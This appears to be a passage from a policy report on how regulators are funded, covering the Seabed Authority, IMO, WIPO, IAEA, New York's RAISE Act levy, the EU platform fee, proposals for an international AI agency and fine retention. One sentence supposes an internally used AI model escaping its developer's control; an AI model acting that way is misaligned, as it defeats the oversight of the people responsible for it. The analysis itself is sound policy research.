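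A 1994 agreement, quoted by the United Nations, requires members to pay the Authority's running costs until it has enough money from other sources to cover them. Their shares follow the United Nations scale, which reflects ability to pay, with a minimum of 0.01% and a maximum of 22%. Kyrgyzstan, whose share is the minimum, owed $1,061 for 2026.

Contractors have also paid an annual charge since 2013. It began at $47,000 per contract and later rose to $60,000, according to the International Seabed Authority (2025). Both amounts were slightly below what the secretariat had proposed. The charge had reached $80,000 by 2022, and a decision by the International Seabed Authority (2025) raises it to $100,000 from January 2027. The charge does not depend on how much a contractor explores, so the Authority earns more from it only by signing more contracts or raising the charge.

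In May the International Seabed Authority published its secretariat's budget request for the next two years, and in July its members approved a smaller sum (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

| Two-year budget | Amount | Change from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26, approved | $26.4m | – |
| 2027–28, requested | $37.9m | +43% |
| 2027–28, approved | $30.7m | +16% |

Contractors should provide $6.2 million of the approved total, or about 20%. That is what 31 contracts would bring in at the new rate.

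### What the first mines would be worth

Mining would change these proportions quickly. In a report on its future finances, the International Seabed Authority (2022) said mining revenue would ultimately pay for its whole administrative budget. The draft rules at the time included a $1 million application fee and an annual fee of about $1 million for each mine in production. Companies would also pay royalties.

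One mine's annual fee would cover 6.5% of the Authority's approved yearly spending. By comparison, one drug approval is worth at most 0.03% of the drug fees the FDA collects. If the exploration charges continued, annual fees from 12 or 13 mines could replace all that member states now pay, even without royalties.

The secretariat would not keep all the extra money, because the Authority must share revenue beyond its costs among states and help countries whose own mines lose business. Member states would still approve the budget, so officials would gain from growth only as far as members let them spend more.

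But the secretariat already cites the coming move from exploration to mining to justify a larger budget. In support of its 2027–28 request, it argued that "institutional readiness must precede revenue flows." This is reasonable, because inspectors need to be in place before the first mine opens. Congress enlarged the NRC for the same reason in the 2000s, but most of the expected reactors were never built.

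U4's *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, an analysis from an anti-corruption research centre, argues that this funding plan can bias the Authority towards mining. It adds that states have a financial reason to approve mining, which would end their contributions. That incentive must be weak, because a state that pays the minimum would save little more than $1,000 a year and one that pays the maximum would save less than $3 million. States that sponsor a contractor or want the metals have much larger interests at stake.

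### Accusations against the former leadership

The accusations of bias mostly concern Michael Lodge, a British lawyer who led the secretariat for nearly eight years. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) reports that he appeared in a 2018 promotional video for DeepGreen, now The Metals Company, which was seeking investors. The same year, he joined executives of another contractor on stage to unveil a mining machine. He also told mining executives privately that he had no major concerns about contractors' performance, although outside reviewers had found in 2016 that some had produced little environmental data in a decade of research. Sandor Mulsow, formerly the Authority's top environmental official, called the Authority "not fit to regulate any activity in international waters."

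In the Los Angeles Times' *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022), the Authority's lawyer replied that meeting contractors and visiting their ships were a proper part of Lodge's job. The lawyer denied any inherent conflict of interest, saying that all regulators have to balance competing interests, and noted that member states, not the secretariat, decide the mining rules.

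Some diplomats thought Lodge was trying to influence those decisions. RNA News' *Row erupts over deep-sea mining as world races to finalise vital regulations* reports a German diplomat's complaint that Lodge had overstepped his duty of neutrality by resisting measures that might slow the first approvals. Lodge answered a similar charge in the International Seabed Authority's *Responses on behalf of Mr Michel W. Lodge, Secretary-General* (2024), saying his contacts with states and contractors were professional and the rules required consensus among members.

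In July 2024 the New York Times also reported allegations that Lodge and 18 current and former staff had misused funds. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement of the ISA Secretariat in response to the New York Times* (2024) rejected them entirely. It said they came from a former employee whom the Authority had refused an allowance, and that no annual audit had found an improper payment. U4 found no sign of an independent investigation into the various allegations in the press, and no mechanism for one, so they remain unproven. A month after the New York Times report, the members replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho (Lipton, 2024, *Agency votes replace official accused rushing start seabed mining*).

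The video and the stage appearance are good evidence that Lodge was publicly close to contractors, but not that fees were the reason. In 2018 a contract brought in less than 1% of the Authority's annual budget. The founding treaty is a better explanation, because it was written on the assumption that mining would happen, and an Authority with nothing to regulate would lose much of its purpose. The treaty also provides for the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, which is not yet operating but for which members approved $794,500 for 2027–28. The Authority's lawyer said a separate board would run it. The Enterprise would still have to follow directives from the council that approves mining contracts.

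### Unfinished rules and a rival permit

The Authority has been writing its mining rules since 2014. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority's 36-member council again failed to finish them in July and will resume in March 2027. States still disagree about how to share the proceeds and which kinds of deposit the rules should cover. Forty-five countries want a moratorium or a pause. Others complain about the delay, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. The secretariat, whatever its preferences, has not been able to hurry the members into approving mines.

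The Metals Company has meanwhile looked for another regulator. In 2025 its American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine many of the areas that its other subsidiaries explore under contracts with the Authority. The United States never joined the treaty and regulates seabed mining under its own 1980 law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected an answer by mid-December.

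The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was breaching its contracts, and two subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal. It was the first contentious case before the tribunal's seabed chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process. The same month, the council extended one subsidiary's exploration contract by five years because the subsidiary had met the renewal criteria. Greenpeace called the extension a dangerous precedent.

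This resembles Countrywide's move to a more lenient bank supervisor, but the council is unlikely to have been trying to keep a payer. At current fees, the two subsidiaries' contracts will bring in $200,000 a year, about 1.3% of the budget. A successful mine outside the Authority's rules is a bigger threat to its income, because other companies could follow and the Authority would lose their future royalties. That gives it a reason both to keep contractors inside its system and to punish those that go around it.

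### The Maritime Organization and the ship registries

The IMO, a United Nations agency, writes the world's rules on ship safety and pollution. It relies on states to enforce them, especially the flag state, where the ship is registered. Many owners choose an open registry, which accepts ships from other countries. More than 55% of the world's merchant fleet is in open registries, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

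The IMO's members approve its budget and then divide it among themselves, mainly by the tonnage of their fleets. Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues* puts Liberia's share at £5.5 million of a £37.5 million budget, or nearly 15%. Because this funding is budget-first, the IMO's income would not rise if every fleet doubled in size, and each state would owe the same amount. If ships moved from Panama's flag to Liberia's, Liberia would pay more and Panama less.

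The registries do have a stake in growth, because they collect fees from ships. According to LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, Liberia has 300 million gross tons of shipping, Panama 228 million and the Marshall Islands nearly 200 million. Together, the three hold about 41% of the world fleet. With a fleet this size, Liberia pays the IMO roughly £1,800 a year for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. Owners can change flags. ISL found that Liberia's fleet recently grew by 6.1% in a year while Panama's shrank by 3.9%. A flag state that enforces rules strictly risks losing ships to one that doesn't, much as a strict bank supervisor risks losing banks.

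It is harder to show that paying more gives a state more influence over the rules. If Liberia stopped paying, the other members would need to pay about 17% more to fill the gap, and Liberia could lose its vote. Large registries have more direct power through the treaties, because many IMO conventions take effect only once enough states have joined and those states together hold a minimum share of world tonnage. A 2004 convention on ships' ballast water needed 30 states with 35% of tonnage, and it did not take effect until 2017. Large flag states would have this power even if every member paid the same dues.

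Companies also take part directly. *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (InfluenceMap, 2017) found that business interests helped represent 31% of the states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee. The three largest registries have formed an association that plans to seek consultative status at the IMO, according to Maritime Professional's *International Flag-State Association Looks to Advancing Role in Policymaking*. That status would give them a joint voice in addition to their governments' seats.

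Large registries have sometimes supported climate rules. In 2021 the Marshall Islands, which has a large registry but is threatened by rising seas, joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 per tonne on shipping's greenhouse gas emissions. The IMO later drew up a weaker carbon-pricing scheme, and in October 2025 its members voted 57 to 49 to delay its adoption by a year. The United States, whose merchant fleet is relatively small, had threatened sanctions against the scheme's supporters. In that dispute, tariffs and access to American ports mattered more than IMO dues.

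### WIPO and the number of patents

WIPO, a United Nations agency in Geneva, runs a system that lets inventors seek patents in many countries with one international application. Fees provide more than nine-tenths of WIPO's income, and fees for these applications alone provide about three-quarters. Member states set the fees, including the basic filing fee of 1,330 Swiss francs, and approve WIPO's spending, but its income depends on how many applications it receives. If applications rose by a tenth and the fees stayed the same, WIPO's total income would rise by about 7%.

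WIPO therefore clearly benefits from more applications, but only national and regional offices can grant patents. WIPO keeps its filing fee even if they all refuse. It can influence demand only indirectly, by making it easier to apply, training officials and advising governments on their laws.

Critics have long argued that WIPO uses this influence to promote patents regardless of whether they help poor countries. In 2007 members responded with a Development Agenda of 45 recommendations for taking account of countries' different needs. However, WIPO's founding convention of 1967 already required it to promote the protection of intellectual property throughout the world, and an official who followed that requirement would encourage patenting even if taxes paid for everything. The growth of industrial research, especially in China, would have produced many more applications whatever WIPO did.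 It is therefore unclear whether the fees have made WIPO promote patents more.

The evidence is stronger for the US patent office, which has a financial interest in patents, as WIPO does, but also decides whether to grant them. Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, found that after the office came to depend on fees, it became relatively more willing to grant the kinds of patents that would earn it the most, including those in fields where owners usually pay the renewal fees that keep a patent in force.

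### The IAEA: more plants to inspect, no more money

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It pays for most of this work from its regular budget, which its 35-member board proposes and a conference of all members approves. States' shares broadly follow the United Nations scale, and the United States pays about a quarter. The IAEA calculates states' payments for inspections separately, which for decades let it charge poorer states less. The number of reactors in a country does not affect the calculation.

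A new nuclear plant brings the IAEA more work but no more income. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members held the regular budget to roughly zero growth after inflation. In those years the IAEA had to deal with Iraq's secret weapons programme, a dispute with North Korea and nuclear material in the former Soviet republics. After 1997 a new type of agreement also gave its inspectors access to more sites and information. In 2003 members agreed to a real increase of about a tenth, phased in over several years. In 2008 an independent commission called for the budget to double by 2020, but members did not agree.

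Assessed contributions removed any financial reason for the IAEA to welcome more reactors, but the agency is still not neutral about nuclear power. Its statutory objective is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It helps countries plan nuclear programmes and funds technical projects, largely through voluntary contributions. The United States separated promotion from regulation in 1974, but the IAEA still both promotes nuclear power and carries out inspections.

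Combining promotion with oversight is less troubling at the IAEA than it was at the old Atomic Energy Commission, because the IAEA does not license reactors. Credible inspections also help the industry, since countries are more willing to sell nuclear technology when inspectors will check how the buyer uses it. The IAEA has been willing to confront members, and in 2006 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Its long budget freeze is a better-documented weakness than any leniency caused by its promotional work.

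### What changes when states are the members

The table checks each body for the three links needed for money to bias a regulator.

| Body | Does growth raise its income? | Would its leaders value that? | Can its decisions affect that income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | Slightly now, greatly if mining starts | Yes, because it would become a full regulator | Yes, because it approves the mines |
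| IMO | No | There is no gain to value | No, its rules mainly affect how states split the bill |
| WIPO | Yes | Probably, though members limit spending | Only indirectly |
| IAEA | No | There is no gain to value | No |

Only the Seabed Authority could satisfy all three conditions, and only once its members allow mining.

International bodies have no legislature to control their budgets, so the states that pay have to do it themselves. At the International Seabed Authority they did so in 2026, when its Finance Committee asked for a smaller budget. The *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) also expressed "grave concern" about some of the secretariat's answers to the committee's questions. Under the 1994 agreement, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on this committee, but only until the Authority can cover its own expenses. Enough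 mining revenue would therefore end the guarantee for the states with the most reason to watch the Authority's spending.

States can also fail to pay. The committee found that 49 members were at least two years behind, including six that had never paid anything. Those six together owed only $91,263, which the Authority could manage without. Losing a state that pays 22% of contributions would be far more serious. No court could easily make that state pay, and the usual penalty is the loss of its vote.

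A larger difference from domestic regulators is that states may represent firms while also helping to regulate them. U4 counted nine countries that in 2025 held or sponsored seabed contracts and had seats on all of the Authority's advisory and decision-making bodies. In 2022 the council's president also headed a contractor. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a contract, the council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. Some groups have only four members, so two governments may be enough to save a contract, or one if others are absent or abstain.

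Assessed contributions would not solve this problem for an AI agency. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers and would also be the agency's largest contributors under a scale like that of the United Nations. The agency would therefore depend for money on the governments most likely to defend the developers, instead of on the developers themselves.

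## The first levies on AI developers, and what proposals for an international agency say about money

From January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will charge the largest AI developers what it costs to administer the act. This is one of the first levies aimed at AI developers. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms a similar fee, which could also apply to some AI services. Both levies are calculated from the regulator's budget, so neither regulator earns more when its industry grows, but both depend on a small number of companies. Proposals for funding an international AI agency are less developed, and they focus more on the influence of donors than on whether the agency would have a stake in the industry's growth.

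### Who pays under the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the act in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, but only "large" ones pay the levy, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

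The revenue test counts everything the corporate group sells, so a large retailer with a frontier model would have to pay even if the model earned nothing. A start-up with an equally powerful model and $400 million of revenue would pay nothing. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, and the state would have to review those reports, so large developers would pay for some of the oversight of small ones.

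The money supports a new office at New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will register large developers, which will send it summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. All frontier developers must tell DIGIT within 72 hours about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

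DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### A bill with no formula for dividing it

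Section 1428 of the act uses budget-first funding, charging large developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the act, including "all direct and indirect costs". If the work costs $10 million and four companies pay, they owe an average of $2.5 million. If a fifth company crosses the revenue threshold, the average falls to $2 million, and the total stays the same unless DIGIT's costs rise.

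"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act does not specify in proportion to what. The table shows three ways to divide a $10 million budget among four imaginary developers.

| Developer | Total revenue | AI revenue | Equal shares | By total revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a technology conglomerate | $400bn | $20bn | $2.5m | $6.34m | $3.57m |
| B, a technology conglomerate | $200bn | $5bn | $2.5m | $3.17m | $0.89m |
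| C, an AI specialist | $30bn | $30bn | $2.5m | $0.48m | $5.36m |
| D, a newer AI specialist | $1bn | $1bn | $2.5m | $0.02m | $0.18m |

Equal shares are the simplest to calculate, but they would cost company D 0.25% of its revenue and company A less than 0.001%. A charge on total revenue would make company A's bill depend mostly on products such as advertising or phones. A charge on AI revenue fits the purpose better, but company A could lower its bill by bundling AI into other products without charging separately for it. Under either revenue measure, one company would pay more than half the budget.

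According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, the department already divides the cost of supervising cryptocurrency firms among them, based partly on the assets they hold for customers and partly on the number of transactions they carry out in New York. It sorts firms into small, medium and large on each measure. It could use similar bands for AI developers, perhaps based on their computing power and their users in New York. Companies would then not have to reveal such exact figures, though a firm just above a boundary would have a reason to reduce the figure it reports.

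The cryptocurrency programme also gives a rough idea of what administering the RAISE Act might cost. Its proposed budget for 2025–26 was about $15.5 million, according to figures published by PEF, a union of state employees. If the Act cost the same to administer and five developers split the cost equally, each would owe $3.1 million, which is about 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a trivial share for one with revenue in the tens of billions.

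### Can a department funded by levies be strict?

The Department of Financial Services has long relied on money from the companies it regulates. It has told the New York State Assembly that assessments on those companies cover its full budget and that it receives nothing from the state's General Fund. The companies include more than 3,000 financial institutions, so the department as a whole has not depended on a few payers.

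The department's record with cryptocurrency firms is mildly reassuring. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting head, previously ran the division that supervises them. She told state legislators that the supervisory team had tripled in size and that the department had collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). This is the department's own account, and the totals do not show whether it treated its largest payers more gently. But charging these firms for supervision clearly did not stop the department from penalising them.

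Asrow's description of DIGIT suggests another possible source of bias. Asrow said the office would keep people in the state safe and also strengthen the state's reputation as a place that "values and invests in cutting edge innovation". The second aim resembles the FCA's secondary duty to support growth. But New York politics can also favour restraint. Spangler reports that in July 2026 Hochul imposed a year-long moratorium on building large data centres.

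DIGIT's broad role could also cause disputes over costs. Developers owe only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, but Asrow called DIGIT a central body for "digital safety and technological governance", which covers much more than frontier models. Someone will have to decide how much of a lawyer's salary or an office lease to charge to the act. With five payers, every $1 million wrongly added to the bill would cost each of them $200,000, so they have a much stronger reason to check it than the thousands of firms that pay the FCA have to check theirs.

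The state legislature can restrain DIGIT's budget too, since Hochul proposed the office as part of the state budget. But the act sets no ceiling on what developers must pay. It also lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements, which would create more work for the office at the developers' expense. An official of the kind Niskanen described would therefore have an incentive to seek more regulation rather than a larger AI industry.

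### Five to ten payers with little chance of escape

Few companies meet both of the act's thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, are the obvious candidates. Microsoft, Amazon and some Chinese developers could also qualify if they have trained a large enough model and that model operates in New York. Between five and ten companies seem likely to pay, and the public will be able to check because DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that register.

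If one of five equal payers disappeared, the department could charge the other four 25% more, so DIGIT would not have to dismiss a fifth of its staff.

Leaving the regulator is also much harder for an AI developer than it was for Countrywide, which could change its banking supervisor without giving up its customers. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York "in whole or in part". A developer could avoid the levy only by keeping its frontier models out of the state, and the lost business would almost certainly cost more than a fee of a few million dollars.

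A developer that refused to pay would break the law, unlike the audit firms that refused to fund the Public Oversight Board's special reviews in 2000. The law firm Davis Polk reads the act as allowing a penalty of $1,000 a day for late payment, in addition to the amount owed. The statute's wording supports a narrower reading, in which the daily penalty applies only to missing or false disclosures and a late payer faces a penalty equal to its assessment. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also links the daily penalty only to disclosures.

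Even on the broader reading, $365,000 a year would not worry a large developer. The act's ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without paying is a stronger threat to large developers. However, the act does not specify how the state would stop a company that ignored the ban, and the attorney general cannot seek the act's penalties of up to $3 million for failure to pay.

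The companies' best chance of avoiding the levy is probably for the federal government to override the state law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court or Congress overrode the whole RAISE Act, DIGIT would lose all these payers at once. Funding DIGIT from taxes would not remove this danger, because the office would still lose its powers.

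### Where favouritism could go unnoticed

The attorney general, rather than DIGIT, is responsible for prosecuting the most important violations. The attorney general is an elected official with a separate enforcement unit and can sue a large developer that conceals an incident or breaks its own safety rules, so a company that persuaded DIGIT to be lenient could still be sued.

But DIGIT will see incident reports first. The act requires DIGIT to consider sending them to the attorney general but lets it decide. If DIGIT did not want to embarrass a company that paid a large share of its budget, it could classify a warning sign as a technical problem and keep the report to itself. The attorney general might still learn of the incident from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

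Outsiders would find it difficult to detect such leniency. New York's public records law will not apply to the incident reports or to the companies' assessments of internal risk. DIGIT will publish an annual report from 2028, but it will anonymize and combine the information on incidents. Secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But it would also keep researchers from comparing DIGIT's treatment of large and small payers, as law firms have done with FINRA's published cases.

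### The European Commission's fee on platforms

Since 2023, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has charged very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The fee comes under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how online services handle illegal content and other risks. The law's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. The Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it among these services, mainly according to how many users each has. Its estimate for 2024 was about €45 million.

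This is another budget-first levy, but with a cap linked to profit. Leaving aside some details, write C for the Commission's costs, u for a provider's users, U for all providers' users and P for the provider's worldwide profit in the previous year. Then:

fee = the smaller of C × u / U and 0.0005 × P

The fee is capped at 0.05% of a provider's profit, however many users it has. A provider with €20 billion of profit pays at most €10 million, one with €200 million pays at most €100,000, and one that made a loss pays nothing. The cap protects services from a charge they cannot afford, but a company that loses money does not have fewer users to supervise as a result. Meta complained that loss-making companies were leaving others to pay a disproportionate share.

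The cap also ties the Commission's fee income more closely to the industry's profits. To collect €45 million at a maximum of 0.05% of profit, the Commission needs payers with combined profits of at least €90 billion. The largest technology companies earn far more than that, so the cap is unlikely to reduce the total, though it can still shift costs between companies. The same cap could greatly reduce the income of a regulator whose industry is young and unprofitable. An AI developer that spent all its revenue on chips and research would owe nothing, however dangerous its models were.

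Meta and TikTok challenged in court how the Commission had calculated their first bills. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those bills, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it through general rules that the European Parliament and the member states could reject. The court left the levy itself in place and kept the fees in effect for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure.

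The ruling has no force in New York, but the RAISE Act presents a similar problem because it leaves an essential part of the levy, the basis for each company's share, to officials. Davis Polk notes that the department can issue regulations after inviting public comment. If the department set the formula that way before sending the first bills, developers would have less to dispute than if they first learned of the method from their invoices. When only a few companies pay and each owes millions, a legal challenge is well worth the cost to any of them.

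### When an AI service counts as a platform

AI companies pay the platform fee only if they offer a service that it covers. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation as a very large search engine. A chatbot built into a social network that the Commission already supervises can add to the Commission's work without giving it another company to charge.

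The number of users is a poor measure of some risks an AI regulator would care about. A company could train a very capable model and use it only internally, where it might help design weapons or escape its developer's control. That model would add nothing to a fee based on public users. New York's act covers internal use, so a fee based only on users would not reflect everything the act covers.

The EU did not extend the platform fee to model developers when it adopted its AI Act in 2024. The AI Office, which oversees the act's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and relies on the EU budget. European taxpayers therefore fund the supervision of models, including those that may be built into services whose supervision platforms pay for. A company that offers both a model and a platform could dispute whether the EU budget or the platform fee should cover an investigation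 into its chatbot.

### What an international agency might cost

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) is one of the few detailed discussions of an international AI agency's finances. It compares the budgets of 20 existing international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost, depending on its job.

| Main job | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
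| Building scientific consensus | $5m–$50m |
| Coordinating countries' policies | $50m–$500m |
| Enforcing standards | $50m–$500m |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100m–$1bn |
| Joint research | $1bn–$10bn |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1bn–$10bn |

An agency that inspects developers belongs in the third row. The range is wide because Curl relied on analogies with bodies such as the IAEA rather than a plan for particular inspections. The budgets of national AI institutes varied almost as much at the time. The British institute had £100 million and the American one $10 million, though the British institute also awarded research grants.

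Curl doubts that a lack of money would be the main obstacle to enforcing standards. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of AI hardware, and have little reason to give an international body control over something they can already restrict themselves. This doubt is reasonable, since a levy could fully fund an inspectorate that would still be useless if countries refused to admit its inspectors.

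### Members, donors and audited companies

Curl prefers to base the agency's funding on compulsory contributions from member states, set by how much each benefits. Curl's models are the IMO, which divides its costs mainly by fleet size, and the World Trade Organization, which uses each member's share of trade. An AI agency could divide its costs by computing capacity or AI revenue. If members agreed on the total budget first, growth in AI would change only how they divided it.

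Curl describes this as aligning the members' incentives with the organisation's, which is true in a limited sense. It might seem fair for countries that gain more from AI to pay more, but the largest contributors would then be the governments most likely to defend their own developers, as under the United Nations scale. Curl suggests separating contributions from voting rights, which would help, and capping each member's contribution, which would limit the damage if one stopped paying.

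The usual penalties for not paying also need more thought. Curl suggests withholding benefits such as scientific reports, computing power or evaluations of AI models, which could work for a research organisation. But if an inspectorate suspended evaluations, it would reward a country that wanted to keep inspectors away from its developers. Taking away a country's vote or its access to shared computing power would be safer, because inspections could continue.

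Curl is most concerned about voluntary contributions. They made up more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and some observers thought the WHO delayed declaring COVID-19 a global emergency for fear of offending China. Curl therefore argues that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions without voluntary contributions. For gifts tied to particular projects, Curl endorses rules proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, including a minimum number of donors and, to address payer concentration, a cap on any one donor's share of a programme's budget.

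The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing options also concerns voluntary funding, but for helping poorer countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. A fund for training and computing could still do useful work if donors lost interest and it shrank. Voluntary funding would suit an inspectorate badly, because inspectors could not responsibly skip inspecting a dangerous model when a donor withdrew.

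Curl also proposes that an AI organisation earn some of its income by charging companies for audits. About 45 companies had the resources to build their own foundation models, and a $200,000 audit of each would raise $9 million a year, which Curl rounds to $10 million. That would cover about 18% of the cost of enforcing standards at the low end of Curl's cost range and 2% at the high end. If only ten companies met a threshold like New York's, the fees would raise $2 million.

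Curl does not discuss whether audit fees could give the organisation a stake in the industry's growth. The stake would probably be small, because the fee for an audit would not rise with a company's revenue. The organisation would earn more by auditing more companies or auditing them more often, which would encourage wider oversight rather than leniency. The fees would be more troubling if companies could choose between several approved auditors, as American banks can choose between supervisors.

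## Whether regulators should keep the fines they impose

An AI agency could also raise money by fining developers. If it kept the fines, it would have little financial reason to be lenient, which might offset a stake in the industry's growth, but it would also gain financially from violations. A single fine on a large developer could exceed many years of the agency's budget. Financial regulators in Britain and the United States mostly work under rules that stop fines from enlarging their budgets, though the rules differ on who gets the money.

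### What a regulator gains by keeping fines

A levy that grows with the industry rewards a regulator for letting firms expand. Letting a regulator keep the fines it imposes rewards it for finding and proving violations, which is part of its job, but the reward depends on how much money a case brings in rather than how much harm it prevents.

Suppose a regulator that keeps its fines can afford only one of two investigations. In the first, it suspects a company of hiding a defect that could kill people. The case would cost $5 million and has a 30% chance of ending in a $10 million fine, so the regulator would lose $2 million on average. In the second, 40 companies have filed reports late. Fining each of them $100,000 would bring in $4 million and cost the regulator $1 million, for a gain of $3 million. The regulator would therefore be $5 million better off, on average, if it pursued the late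 reports instead of the defect.

A regulator that keeps its fines earns nothing when its inspectors persuade a company to fix a defect before it causes a violation. A regulator that counts on $20 million of fines a year will also be short of money if firms start to obey the rules. It may then pursue smaller violations, write rules that are easy to break, or hesitate to close down a repeat offender. It also still benefits slightly from the industry's growth, because a larger industry will usually commit more violations.

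### Britain's cap and rebate

Until 2012, the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, used the fines it collected to reduce other firms' fees. That June it fined Barclays for attempting to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, so rival banks stood to benefit from lower fees. The Chancellor, George Osborne, told the House of Commons that he did not think this was right (Parallel Parliament, *LIBOR (FSA Investigation)*, 2012). The government changed the rule, backdating it to April to cover the Barclays fine.

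Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended, the FCA now keeps only enough of the fines it collects to cover its enforcement costs for the year and pays the rest to the Treasury. It gives the retained money to firms as a discount on the next year's fees, and any firm it has fined gets no discount that year. The discount lowers firms' fees but doesn't change how much the FCA can spend. For 2026/27 it is £72.4 million, about 9% of the FCA's budget.

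Because of the cap, the discount barely changes when the FCA collects more in fines. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows that it collected £180.1 million in penalties in 2024/25 and kept about £71 million, then collected £124.9 million in 2025/26 and kept about £72 million. The act also forbids the FCA to take its own expenses into account when it sets its policy on the size of penalties.

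The arrangement still makes enforcement cheap for the firms that fund the FCA. When fines exceed enforcement costs, as they did in both years, the FCA can spend another £1 million on enforcement and deduct it from the fines it would otherwise pass to the Treasury. If it spends the £1 million on supervision instead, the firms pay. The Treasury limits this effect by restricting which costs the FCA can deduct. Its *Directions to the Financial Conduct Authority (“FCA”) by the Treasury* allow the direct costs of the enforcement division but no share of corporate overheads.

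The 2012 change gives a rough test of whether the old rule had encouraged fines. Mondaq's *FSA Calendar Year End Update 2012* put that year's fines at £310 million by December 20, more than four times the 2011 total, even though the industry had just lost its claim to the surplus. But a single LIBOR fine on the Swiss bank UBS made up £160 million of this, and the number of firms fined was about the same as in 2011. The LIBOR scandal could easily have hidden any effect of the change. There was also little reason to expect a large effect, because the old rule had not enlarged the regulator's own budget.

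### Where American regulators send the money

| Regulator | Use of penalties | Can a larger fine help its finances? |
|---|---|---|
| FCA (UK) | Discount on firms' fees up to enforcement costs, then the Treasury | No, but it can lower fees |
| FINRA | Technology, training and education, or reserves if they run low | Yes, by sparing its reserves |
| SEC | Harmed investors or the Treasury | No |
| PCAOB | Accounting scholarships | No |
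| CFPB | Victims first, then consumer education | Hardly |

FINRA comes closest to keeping its fines. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, not counting $3.4 million of illegal profits it ordered brokers to give up. It assumes no fine revenue in its budget and does not base pay on fines. It can spend the money only on listed purposes, such as new technology or training, and its board or finance committee must approve each use.

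These restrictions are weaker than they look, because a regulator can still gain from fines kept in a separate account. FINRA spent $84.9 million in 2025 on things that fines were allowed to fund, including $10.4 million for examiners' tools and $8.8 million for staff training. Fines covered all but $10.7 million, which FINRA paid from its reserves and operating surplus. Another $10 million in fines would therefore have left it $10 million better off. FINRA's financial stake in fines is small, though, since they equalled less than 5% of its operating revenue.

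The SEC cannot spend its penalties on itself. It can distribute them to harmed investors, and most of the rest goes to the Treasury, with some set aside to reward whistleblowers. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports civil penalties of about $1.3 billion for fiscal 2025, excluding one long-running fraud case and sums that defendants had satisfied in other proceedings.

Officials who can't keep the fines they impose may still want large ones for the sake of their reputation. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), the legal scholars Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue that such enforcers pursue money because it is an easy measure of success. The SEC seems to fit this pattern. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines Surge on Biden Enforcements Now Shifting Under Trump* (2026), the agency once issued a press release about a record quarter for enforcement actions, and its current chairman, Paul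 Atkins, has criticised approaches that "prioritized volume and record-setting penalties over true investor protection." Atkins has political reasons to criticise the previous leadership, but the press release suggests that the SEC valued high numbers.

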